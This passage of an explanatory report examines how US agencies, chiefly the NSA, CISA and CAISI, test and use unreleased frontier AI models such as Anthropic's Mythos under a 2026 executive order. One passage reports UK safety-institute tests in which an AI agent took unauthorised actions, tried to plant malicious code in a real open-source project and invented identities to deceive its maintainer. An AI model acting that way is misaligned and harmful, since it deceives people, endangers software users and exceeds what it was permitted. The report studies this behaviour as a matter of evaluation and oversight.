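# When the Same Government Agency Tests a Frontier AI Model and Uses It Before Release

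## What is a pre-release access window, and which agencies get one?

A pre-release access window is the period in which a government body can use an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it more widely. In the United States, these windows concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials want early access both to check whether a model is dangerous, for instance whether it could help criminals break into computer networks, and to use it for the government's own work. In some cases, one agency does both. The clearest example is the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, protects national security systems and, since June 2026, decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling.

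That combination creates a possible conflict of interest. An agency that gains from using a model may judge it too kindly, keep quiet about software flaws it finds with the model's help, or grow too close to the company that supplies it. The severity of the risk depends partly on what an agency is allowed to do during the window, and the government has kept the most important rules about this secret.

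Government agencies get early access to models in several ways. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days. A civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department has separate, older agreements with five companies. Developers also deal with agencies directly, or run early-access programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a powerful model for security work. Most of the government's known work with unreleased models comes through these direct dealings and company programmes rather than through the 30-day window.

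### Testing a model and using it

"Frontier" is a relative term. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Because each release changes what counts as frontier, a threshold that covers a handful of dangerous models in June may cover many ordinary ones by December, and whoever sets it has to keep updating it.

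Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and what harm it could cause. To test hacking ability, evaluators typically give the model practice targets, such as a program with known flaws or a simulated company network, and measure how often it breaks in and how much help it needs. They may also try prompts meant to get around its safeguards. They test before release so that the developer can still act on an adverse finding, meaning a result that supports delaying, restricting or changing the release. For example, the developer might add safeguards or first release the model to a small group of vetted customers.

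Operational use means using the model for the agency's own tasks. This can be defensive, meaning that it protects systems. For example, an agency might have a model search its own software for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone break a system's security, so that engineers can repair them. Operational use can also be offensive, meaning that it helps break into systems, as when the model searches a foreign government's software for a vulnerability and writes an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of it.

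Testing a model's hacking skill and using the model to hack can look identical from the outside. Suppose an analyst gives a model the code of a widely used program and tells it to find a way in. The run produces a score if the analyst already knows the flaw, but if nobody knew of it, the run produces a zero-day, a vulnerability that the program's maker has not yet heard about. A realistic test can therefore give the agency a vulnerability to use in its operations. Testing differs from use in the choice of target and in what the agency does with the output, so a rule about who may access the model does not by itself settle what they may do with it.

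### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The American window grew out of alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. By late April, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and infrastructure, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described White House plans for a voluntary scheme in which the NSA might handle classified testing.

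President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up the access window: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the CISA director. They had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

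The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The same officials set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to that score, or why the model reached it.

The NSA director then decides whether a particular model qualifies, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, who objected that the agency makes the call "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Developers cannot opt out of this decision and can refuse only the next step, handing over the model.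 Section 3 imposes no penalty or duty on a developer just because its model qualifies.

Someone in the government presumably has to run an unreleased model to score it, and the order lets developers approach the government about models still under development. This implies that the government gets some access before the designation, and so before the 30 days begin. The order does not specify how long this earlier access may last or what limits apply to it.

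After the designation, the developer can give "the Federal Government" access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together select these partners, organisations that receive the model after the government and before the public. Some press accounts, such as *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe the window as 30 days before public release. This omits the time the trusted partners have the model before the public does, which adds to the government's lead.

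An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cut to 30 days was probably an improvement, because 90 days is longer than a model's whole product cycle. The cut also leaves testers with a third of the time, and if an agency wants to use the model for its own work, that work and the testing have to share the 30 days.

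Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is a little weaker than a ban on mandatory government approval of new models, which is how journalists usually describe it. The clause does not change the government's powers under other laws, and officials soon used them. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and released it broadly only in July, after the administration had agreed.

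The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees these events as licensing in practice, though not in name, and the LessWrong commentary reached much the same view based only on the order. The events do not show that a company would face consequences for declining the 30-day window, which did not yet exist when the export controls were imposed. But every developer now deciding whether to volunteer a model has seen the government stop a release by other means. The window is legally voluntary, but developers are probably less free to decline than that word suggests.

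### Nothing in the order confines the window to testing

Section 3 does not include wording, such as "for evaluation", that would limit the access window to testing. The closest it comes to a limit is a list of conditions on access, which ends with "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Grammatically, "use" could mean rules on what agencies may do with the model, or only rules on how they treat the developer's intellectual property. Either way, Trump left the content of those requirements to the officials who would write the framework.

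Elsewhere in the order, the same agencies have defensive work to do. Section 2 is about strengthening government and private networks, and its assignments overlap with those in Section 3:

| Body | Part in testing and access | Part in defence |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps build the benchmark and framework; its director designates covered models | Advises on the vulnerability clearinghouse; belongs to the Department of War, which must prioritise the defence of its own systems |
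| CISA | Helps build the benchmark and framework; advises on designations | Issues binding directives for civilian agencies; helps others obtain security tools, including covered models |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark and framework | Leads the vulnerability clearinghouse |
| Commerce, through its standards institute | Advises on the benchmark and framework | No assignment |

CISA's duties show the overlap most clearly. It helps set the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, and it must also help federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate. The order's examples of these operators include rural hospitals and community banks. Trump and his advisers evidently saw covered models as useful as well as dangerous. The order does not place this wider distribution within the 30 days, so it could happen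 after release.

The order explicitly assigns the NSA less defensive work, but the agency still has its standing missions. The order also directs the Committee on National Security Systems to prioritise defending the systems that the NSA protects. Section 3 does not mention the NSA's other mission, foreign intelligence, and nothing in the section removes that mission or keeps it separate.

A second document from June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), more directly encourages use. In it, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive partnerships" with the AI industry and to get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the memorandum also encourages agencies to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one company. "Without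 delay" may mean no more than promptly after release. Still, an NSA official who receives a strong new model for testing is under a presidential instruction to get strong new models to colleagues quickly, and Section 3 contains no contrary instruction.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Kosiba did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. The NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally when Kosiba spoke, under a separate arrangement with Anthropic.

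### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Commerce Department's route is older and looks more like ordinary product testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small civilian unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and it made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share frontier models for national security testing before public release, as PYMNTS reported in *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to the Miami Herald.

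Testing is the only purpose in these public descriptions. Officials do not block releases under the agreements, though the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that the reviews could shape how and when a model comes out. CAISI's mandate also includes testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the unit's new name, its tasks include leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI does not spy or defend networks, so it lacks the NSA's obvious reason to want a model for itself. But it has other interests, because it is industry's main contact point in the government and its duties include opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American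 technology.

The civilian route also involves agencies that would use a model. CAISI works with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to develop and run tests. It also oversees a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the NSA, among others. Including these agencies in testing makes sense because few civilians know much about nuclear secrets or advanced hacking. But it also means that people from an operational agency may handle a model that its developer supplied for evaluation. It is not publicly known what they may take back to their home agencies.

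CAISI's place in the government has become less certain since the order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described officials competing for control of AI policy, with CAISI reportedly in line for a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, although the order gives its parent institute only an advisory one. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November an Associated Press investigation, which PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), found that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The civilian testers,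 already close to the officials running the 30-day scheme, are moving closer to them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### The framework nobody outside has read

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see details. The official responded that the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

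On 4 August White House staff went through the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* has the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed (the developer keeps control of it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
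- During the 30 days, only a limited number of government employees can reach the model. It sits in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who has access.
- Officials from several offices conduct the review, not a single agency.
- The White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible instead of early versions.

Under the order, hacking ability alone makes a model "covered", whereas the framework's "national security risks" could also include biological or chemical weapons. The framework is narrower in another respect, because it excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) confirmed the exclusion and noted that Cairncross was promoting American open models abroad on the day the White House announced it. A company can restrict or withdraw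 a closed model after a bad result, but nobody can recall an open one, so testing before release ought to be most valuable for the models the framework leaves out.

Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, because the model is close to what the public will get, but it leaves the company less time to change anything. A nearly finished model is also the version an agency would most want for its own work.

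The access controls are real safeguards, but mainly against theft and leaks. Keeping the model in a secure room and logging who uses it would not stop cleared analysts from using it offensively. Much depends on whether the logs also record what the analysts did with the model, and on who reads them. If the high-security environment belongs to the government, the developer may have no way to check how the model is used. Review by several offices is a more promising check on a conflict of interest, provided that some of those offices have no use for the model and can see the NSA's results. The accounts of the meeting don't include these details.

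Attempts to get the framework's text have mostly failed. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. The group explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that it wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked for publication. Their letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected specifically to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

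The government responded quickly to the lawsuit with 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reported on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that nearly everything of substance was blacked out. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic questions as open, such as which models the framework covers and who has seen it. By early November, the administration had declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If officials have amended the framework since August, they have not announced it.

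### What an agency may do during the 30 days

It is therefore not known whether an agency may use a model operationally during the window. Nothing in the order forbids it. The framework could forbid it through its "use" requirements, and a developer could presumably insist on such a term, since it can decline to take part. The reported limits on staff access fit a testing-only rule fairly well, but they fit small-scale operational use equally well. NSPM-11 also instructs that the best models be supplied without delay, which makes it hard to assume that the drafters limited the window to testing.

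It is also unclear whether the NSA or anyone else has yet received a model this way. Defense One cautioned that Kosiba's remarks in August did not establish that the framework was fully operating. Several companies had by then given the government early access outside the framework. Google said on 21 July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release, before the framework was complete. Work with models received outside the framework can't establish what the 30-day rules allow, though it is evidence of what agencies do with early access.

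Other, smaller gaps would matter to anyone trying to police the arrangement. The government has not said which agencies count as "the Federal Government" for this purpose, or whether it may share a model or its test results with allies. It also has not said whether an agency must give up its copy of the model on day 31, when the trusted partners get access, or may keep using it.

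## What have agencies done with frontier models they received early?

Almost everything the public knows about agencies using unreleased models concerns Anthropic's Mythos models, and most of it concerns the NSA. Officials have rarely discussed this on the record, so reporters have relied on anonymous sources. Those sources agree that the NSA has used Mythos to look for flaws in American government networks, but their accounts of its use against foreign networks are less consistent.

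### What Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of these models, on 7 April 2026, together with a programme for sharing it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws previously unknown to the software's developers) within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control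 of the machine.

The maintainers have patched all of these, which is fairly good evidence that the flaws were real. Outsiders could not check the total of thousands in the same way. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that it could later use to prove what it had found.

Finding a flaw is also only part of breaking in. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers tested how fast Mythos could turn public patches into attacks. Even with the patches to work from, Mythos crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 kernel flaws they tried but produced only eight distinct working exploits. The first took 31 minutes and the slowest almost six hours.

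Eleven outside organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic offered it for finding and fixing weaknesses in the partners' own systems and in open-source software, and expected the work to include penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Partners were to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", which would allow an intelligence agency to share very little.

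These public terms are defensive, and Anthropic described the programme the same way in the model's system card, which sets out its tests and risks. But at the launch, the company disclosed that it had been discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, and that a company official would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon.

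By 2 June the programme's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into a broader scheme for vetted security professionals, which also covers newer models.

### How the NSA has used Mythos

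Anthropic did not name the NSA as a recipient of Mythos Preview. The agency's access became public on 19 April, when Axios reported, citing two sources, that it was using the model. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it, but other recipients were mostly scanning their own systems.

The news was awkward for the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA and had been trying since February to cut Anthropic off. The department wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred the military from using its products. The NSA kept its access because its supply was exempt from the ban, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.

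In June, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) gave a rough order of events. The NSA reportedly first used Mythos on its own systems, then began testing Microsoft systems for vulnerabilities, and then started exploring offensive operations. The Microsoft testing is hard to classify as defensive or offensive because governments around the world use Microsoft's products. A flaw in Windows could help the NSA protect an American network or enter a foreign one. Microsoft also had access to Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner, so its engineers may have found some of the same flaws.

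The report of offensive work came from the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the fullest summary, says Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help staff use Mythos and adapt it for "specialized applications". The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting in active operations or only customising the model and advising on its use. The sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran.

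Other outlets repeated this with varying confidence. Semafor wrote that the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for hacking, while Curry thought it unclear whether the agency had used the model in any live operation. The Decoder's headline mentioned operations against China and Iran, but its article said only that Mythos "could be used" to break into networks there. All of them relied on the same Financial Times article, so they count as one source. The presence of the engineers is probably the most reliable part of the account, because people familiar with the arrangement would know about that directly, whereas what they said about China and Iran was a prediction.

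The New York Times published a second, apparently independent account in August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Officials told the newspaper that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for potential weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Current and former officials also described tests to gauge Mythos's "potential to hack into highly protected foreign networks".

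These two descriptions of the foreign work differ slightly. The NSA could gauge the model's potential on a laboratory copy of a foreign network without touching the real one. Looking for weaknesses in the real network is reconnaissance, which counts as offensive use even if nobody breaks in. Defense One, summarising the Times, used the milder description, that the agency was evaluating the model's ability to find such weaknesses.

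The word "experimental" does not establish how much the NSA used Mythos either. The Pentagon was still banning Anthropic's products from most military work, so the word may describe the exception that let the NSA keep the model rather than the extent of its use. One recently departed senior official told the Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". That suggests the NSA's use was more than an experiment, although the official was defending the agency's access and had a reason to stress its value.

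The evidence for defensive work is stronger. Senior NSA officials argued within the government that without Mythos it would be far harder for them to find and patch vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems. Curry had already reported in June that the agency used the model on its own systems, and accounts of an exercise that month, described below, also suggest defensive use.

### The exercise on classified networks

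On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and had taken hours instead of weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

The remark attracted little attention until The Economist quoted it. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* traced how social media users then dropped the context and turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach". Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, responded that reading Warner literally would be a mistake. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos "alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats.

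Two anonymous accounts then narrowed the claim. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that a US official had told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that the work was a red-teaming exercise on internal networks. In red-teaming, an organisation authorises staff to attack its own systems so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. KIRO 7 carried an Associated Press story, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, in which a US official said on 23 June that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests through Glasswing. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

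The corrected version is still striking, because neither official denied that Mythos had quickly found flaws in some of the government's most sensitive systems. But finding a flaw in a system is a much weaker result than breaking into it, as Anthropic's Windows test showed. The officials also did not say how many systems the testers examined, how serious the flaws were, or how much human experts helped. The government normally keeps classified networks apart from the public internet, so a red team that begins inside one has already passed an important barrier. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether a foreign hacker with Mythos could get in.

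The exercise was both an evaluation and a defensive use of the model. A list of flaws in a classified network is useful to the people who have to repair it. The speed at which Mythos produced that list also shows how capable it is, and Warner cited the result as such when arguing for mandatory testing before release. Rudd, Warner's source, also designates covered frontier models. A rule limiting the NSA's use of early models to testing would probably have permitted this exercise, and so would a rule limiting it to defense.

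As officials have described it, the exercise was more useful for defence than as an evaluation. Unlike evaluators' usual practice targets, the networks contained an unknown number of flaws, so nobody can calculate what share Mythos missed. The public accounts also don't compare Mythos with another model or with a human team working alone. The missing comparison with other models matters because more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders argued, in a letter to the government quoted by KIRO 7, that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models for the same work. The comparison matters little to defenders, who need to repair a real flaw whichever model found it.

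Joshi's source added that the red teams' authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing and that they lost it after the June export controls. But another person told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under "prior arrangements". If those arrangements were separate from Glasswing, Glasswing's defensive terms may have covered the red teams but not the staff exploring offensive operations. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has published the terms of the agency's access.

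### CISA's later start

CISA arguably had the most obvious defensive use for Mythos, but still did not have it in late April. Axios noted that the industries CISA works with were by then deeply worried about AI-driven attacks.

In the following weeks, officials discussed making CISA the hub for using Mythos to scan networks across the federal government. Three people with knowledge of the talks, including a White House official, described them to Nextgov/FCW (*White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, Washington Technology, 2026). *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA had full access by about 10 June, but that the White House had still not given it clear guidance on using the model. That date was roughly two months after the launch and at least seven weeks after the NSA had the model.

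An inside source later said that CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which carries out security assessments and authorised hacking exercises for other federal agencies, was using Mythos to scan government software. CPO Magazine reported that the team concentrated on code the government maintains itself and had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, but noted that nobody had publicly confirmed this. The sources did not name the agencies whose code the team had scanned. The account is plausible, since this is the team's normal job and the NSA and private companies were using Mythos in much the same way.

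### Early access for testing alone

Some agencies have received early models with no sign that they used them operationally, and CAISI is the main American example. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that developers sometimes give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so that its staff can see what the underlying model can do. Such versions would also suit an agency that wanted to hack with them, because they would refuse fewer requests. It therefore matters whether staff on loan from operational agencies can access these versions.

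CAISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also informed a release decision. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model's launch to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. CAISI then did more testing, with OpenAI's technical experts in Washington to answer questions, before the administration accepted the wide release, according to the one source Axios cited. Federal customers got GPT-5.6 through an approved commercial service in August, after the public did. There is no public evidence that any agency used it for its own work before then, although some of the approved partners could have been agencies.

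The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had early access to Mythos. Its tests show that evaluations can also affect systems outside the laboratory. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in 122 test runs, AISI's researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one run, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not use the model under these conditions.

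Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they got access to Mythos Preview through AISI, which tests frontier models for the British government. Axios did not report what they did with the model.

### Which uses were testing, defence or offence

The reported uses fall into these categories, though some fit more than one:

| Use | Category | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
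| CAISI tests GPT-5.6 and other unreleased models | Testing | Strong for the testing programme; one anonymous source for the details on GPT-5.6 |
| AISI tests Mythos 5 | Testing | Strong; AISI reported the unauthorised actions itself |
| NSA red teams test classified networks with Mythos | Testing and defence | Strong that it happened; weak on how far Mythos got |
| NSA looks for flaws in military networks | Defence | Fairly strong; several reports, all anonymous |
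| CISA scans government code | Defence | Moderate; anonymous and unconfirmed |
| NSA tests Microsoft systems | Defence or offence | Weak; purpose unknown |
| NSA looks for weaknesses in foreign networks | Offence, or testing for it | Moderate for exploration; no confirmed live operation |

None of these uses is known to have happened during the executive order's 30-day window. Most could not have, because they took place before officials finished the framework in early August. The New York Times account appeared later that month, but it describes an arrangement the NSA already had with Anthropic.

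The framework was nominally ready by 27 August, when Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and that "we're going to take advantage of that". The second remark is the clearest on-the-record sign that the NSA intends to use the models as well as test them. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" the models' output and the NSA's use of them to make sure the agency complied with the law. According to Defense One, this referred to surveillance law and the NSA's internal rules, which is a different issue from keeping testing separate from use.

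Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards and limited it to selected American organisations, which made it a natural candidate for the 30-day window, but it is unclear whether any agency received it that way. Under the older arrangements, the NSA had a longer lead over the public than the window would allow. The agency had Mythos Preview by 19 April, at least 51 days before Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a restricted version of a newer Mythos model.

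## Why let the same agency test a model and use it?

The case for having one agency both test and use frontier models developed in spring 2026, while officials were still fighting over who should test them. Much of the case is persuasive, but its supporters mostly argued either that intelligence agencies should help with testing or that the government should be able to use new models early. Both could happen without the same agency testing and using a model.

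### The dispute over who should lead

In May, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to regulate AI*, national security officials thought that if a model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, intelligence agencies rather than a civilian standards body had to evaluate it before release. Commerce Department officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests.

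One person called the contest a "knife fight" in a Washington Post report, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku). *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) says CAISI took down a web page announcing its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, reportedly because of White House "sensitivity". Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Under that plan, an agency would get a model to study and perhaps use, but its findings would not directly affect the release.

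The same month, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for giving the NSA early access. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Himes called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are", wanted it to have "the most capable hacking tools", and said "it would be insane not to do that". Himes was talking about tools for the NSA to use, though people often cite his remarks in support of its role in testing. On evaluation, he thought Commerce should have a role too, and that people "across the government" should be examining the models' capabilities. His views are compatible with the NSA judging the models, but don't require it.

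The June executive order mostly favoured the security side. It did not create the intelligence centre, but it let the NSA director decide which models are covered and left Commerce with a consulting role. The dispute continued, now partly between the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

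Congress has not settled the matter either. A draft bill would write CAISI into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint a director to oversee evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Meanwhile, the intelligence side has gained influence in the White House. In October, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

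Commerce's prediction that companies would stay away is hard to check because the government hasn't named the participants. Some companies may also be taking part because they are afraid to refuse after the June export controls.

### Few people can judge hacking ability

Testing a model's hacking ability requires people with hacking skills. They have to tell a working exploit from a crash, choose targets that resemble systems worth attacking, and notice when a model failed only because they gave it poor tools. Such people are scarce. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that Google's charitable arm funded, describes a relatively small number of technical experts, almost all of them in the private sector.

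Within the government, the NSA has the strongest claim to test frontier models, partly because the other candidates are weak. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes CISA as "in tatters" after the administration cut a third of its staff and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The Treasury knows about threats to banks but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacks wider expertise. CAISI is tiny. The NSA largely escaped steep cuts, although it lost leaders in a 2025 purge. Even the Office of Senator Budd (2026), in a letter defending CAISI, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise". Setting up a team elsewhere would probably mean hiring the same few people away from the NSA or from the companies whose models they would test.

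This is a good reason for the NSA to take part in testing, but a weaker one for it to be in charge. Uren said the government should draw on the intelligence agencies' deep expertise, but thought they "shouldn't own model assessment entirely", because AI's implications are too wide. For example, the NSA doesn't specialise in biological or chemical weapons. That objection applies less to the order's designation, which depends only on hacking ability, than to a general review of a model's dangers.

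CAISI has also already done dozens of evaluations. Its size would matter more if the law required testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are only about five frontier developers, though, the institute thinks government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. That suggests CAISI needs more staff, but it doesn't justify giving its work to an agency that has its own uses for the models.

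Specialists can also work under someone else's command. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recommends funding CAISI and running joint evaluations with experts from CISA, the NSA and the Energy Department. The military already separates expertise from leadership to some extent. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* describes a task force that assesses how to deploy commercial models safely on highly classified networks. Most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, but a Cyber Command officer leads it. The separation is very limited, since one general heads both Cyber Command and the NSA. Lending staff has a similar weakness, because an NSA specialist who spends a month at CAISI still expects to return to the NSA.

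### Real systems and long use

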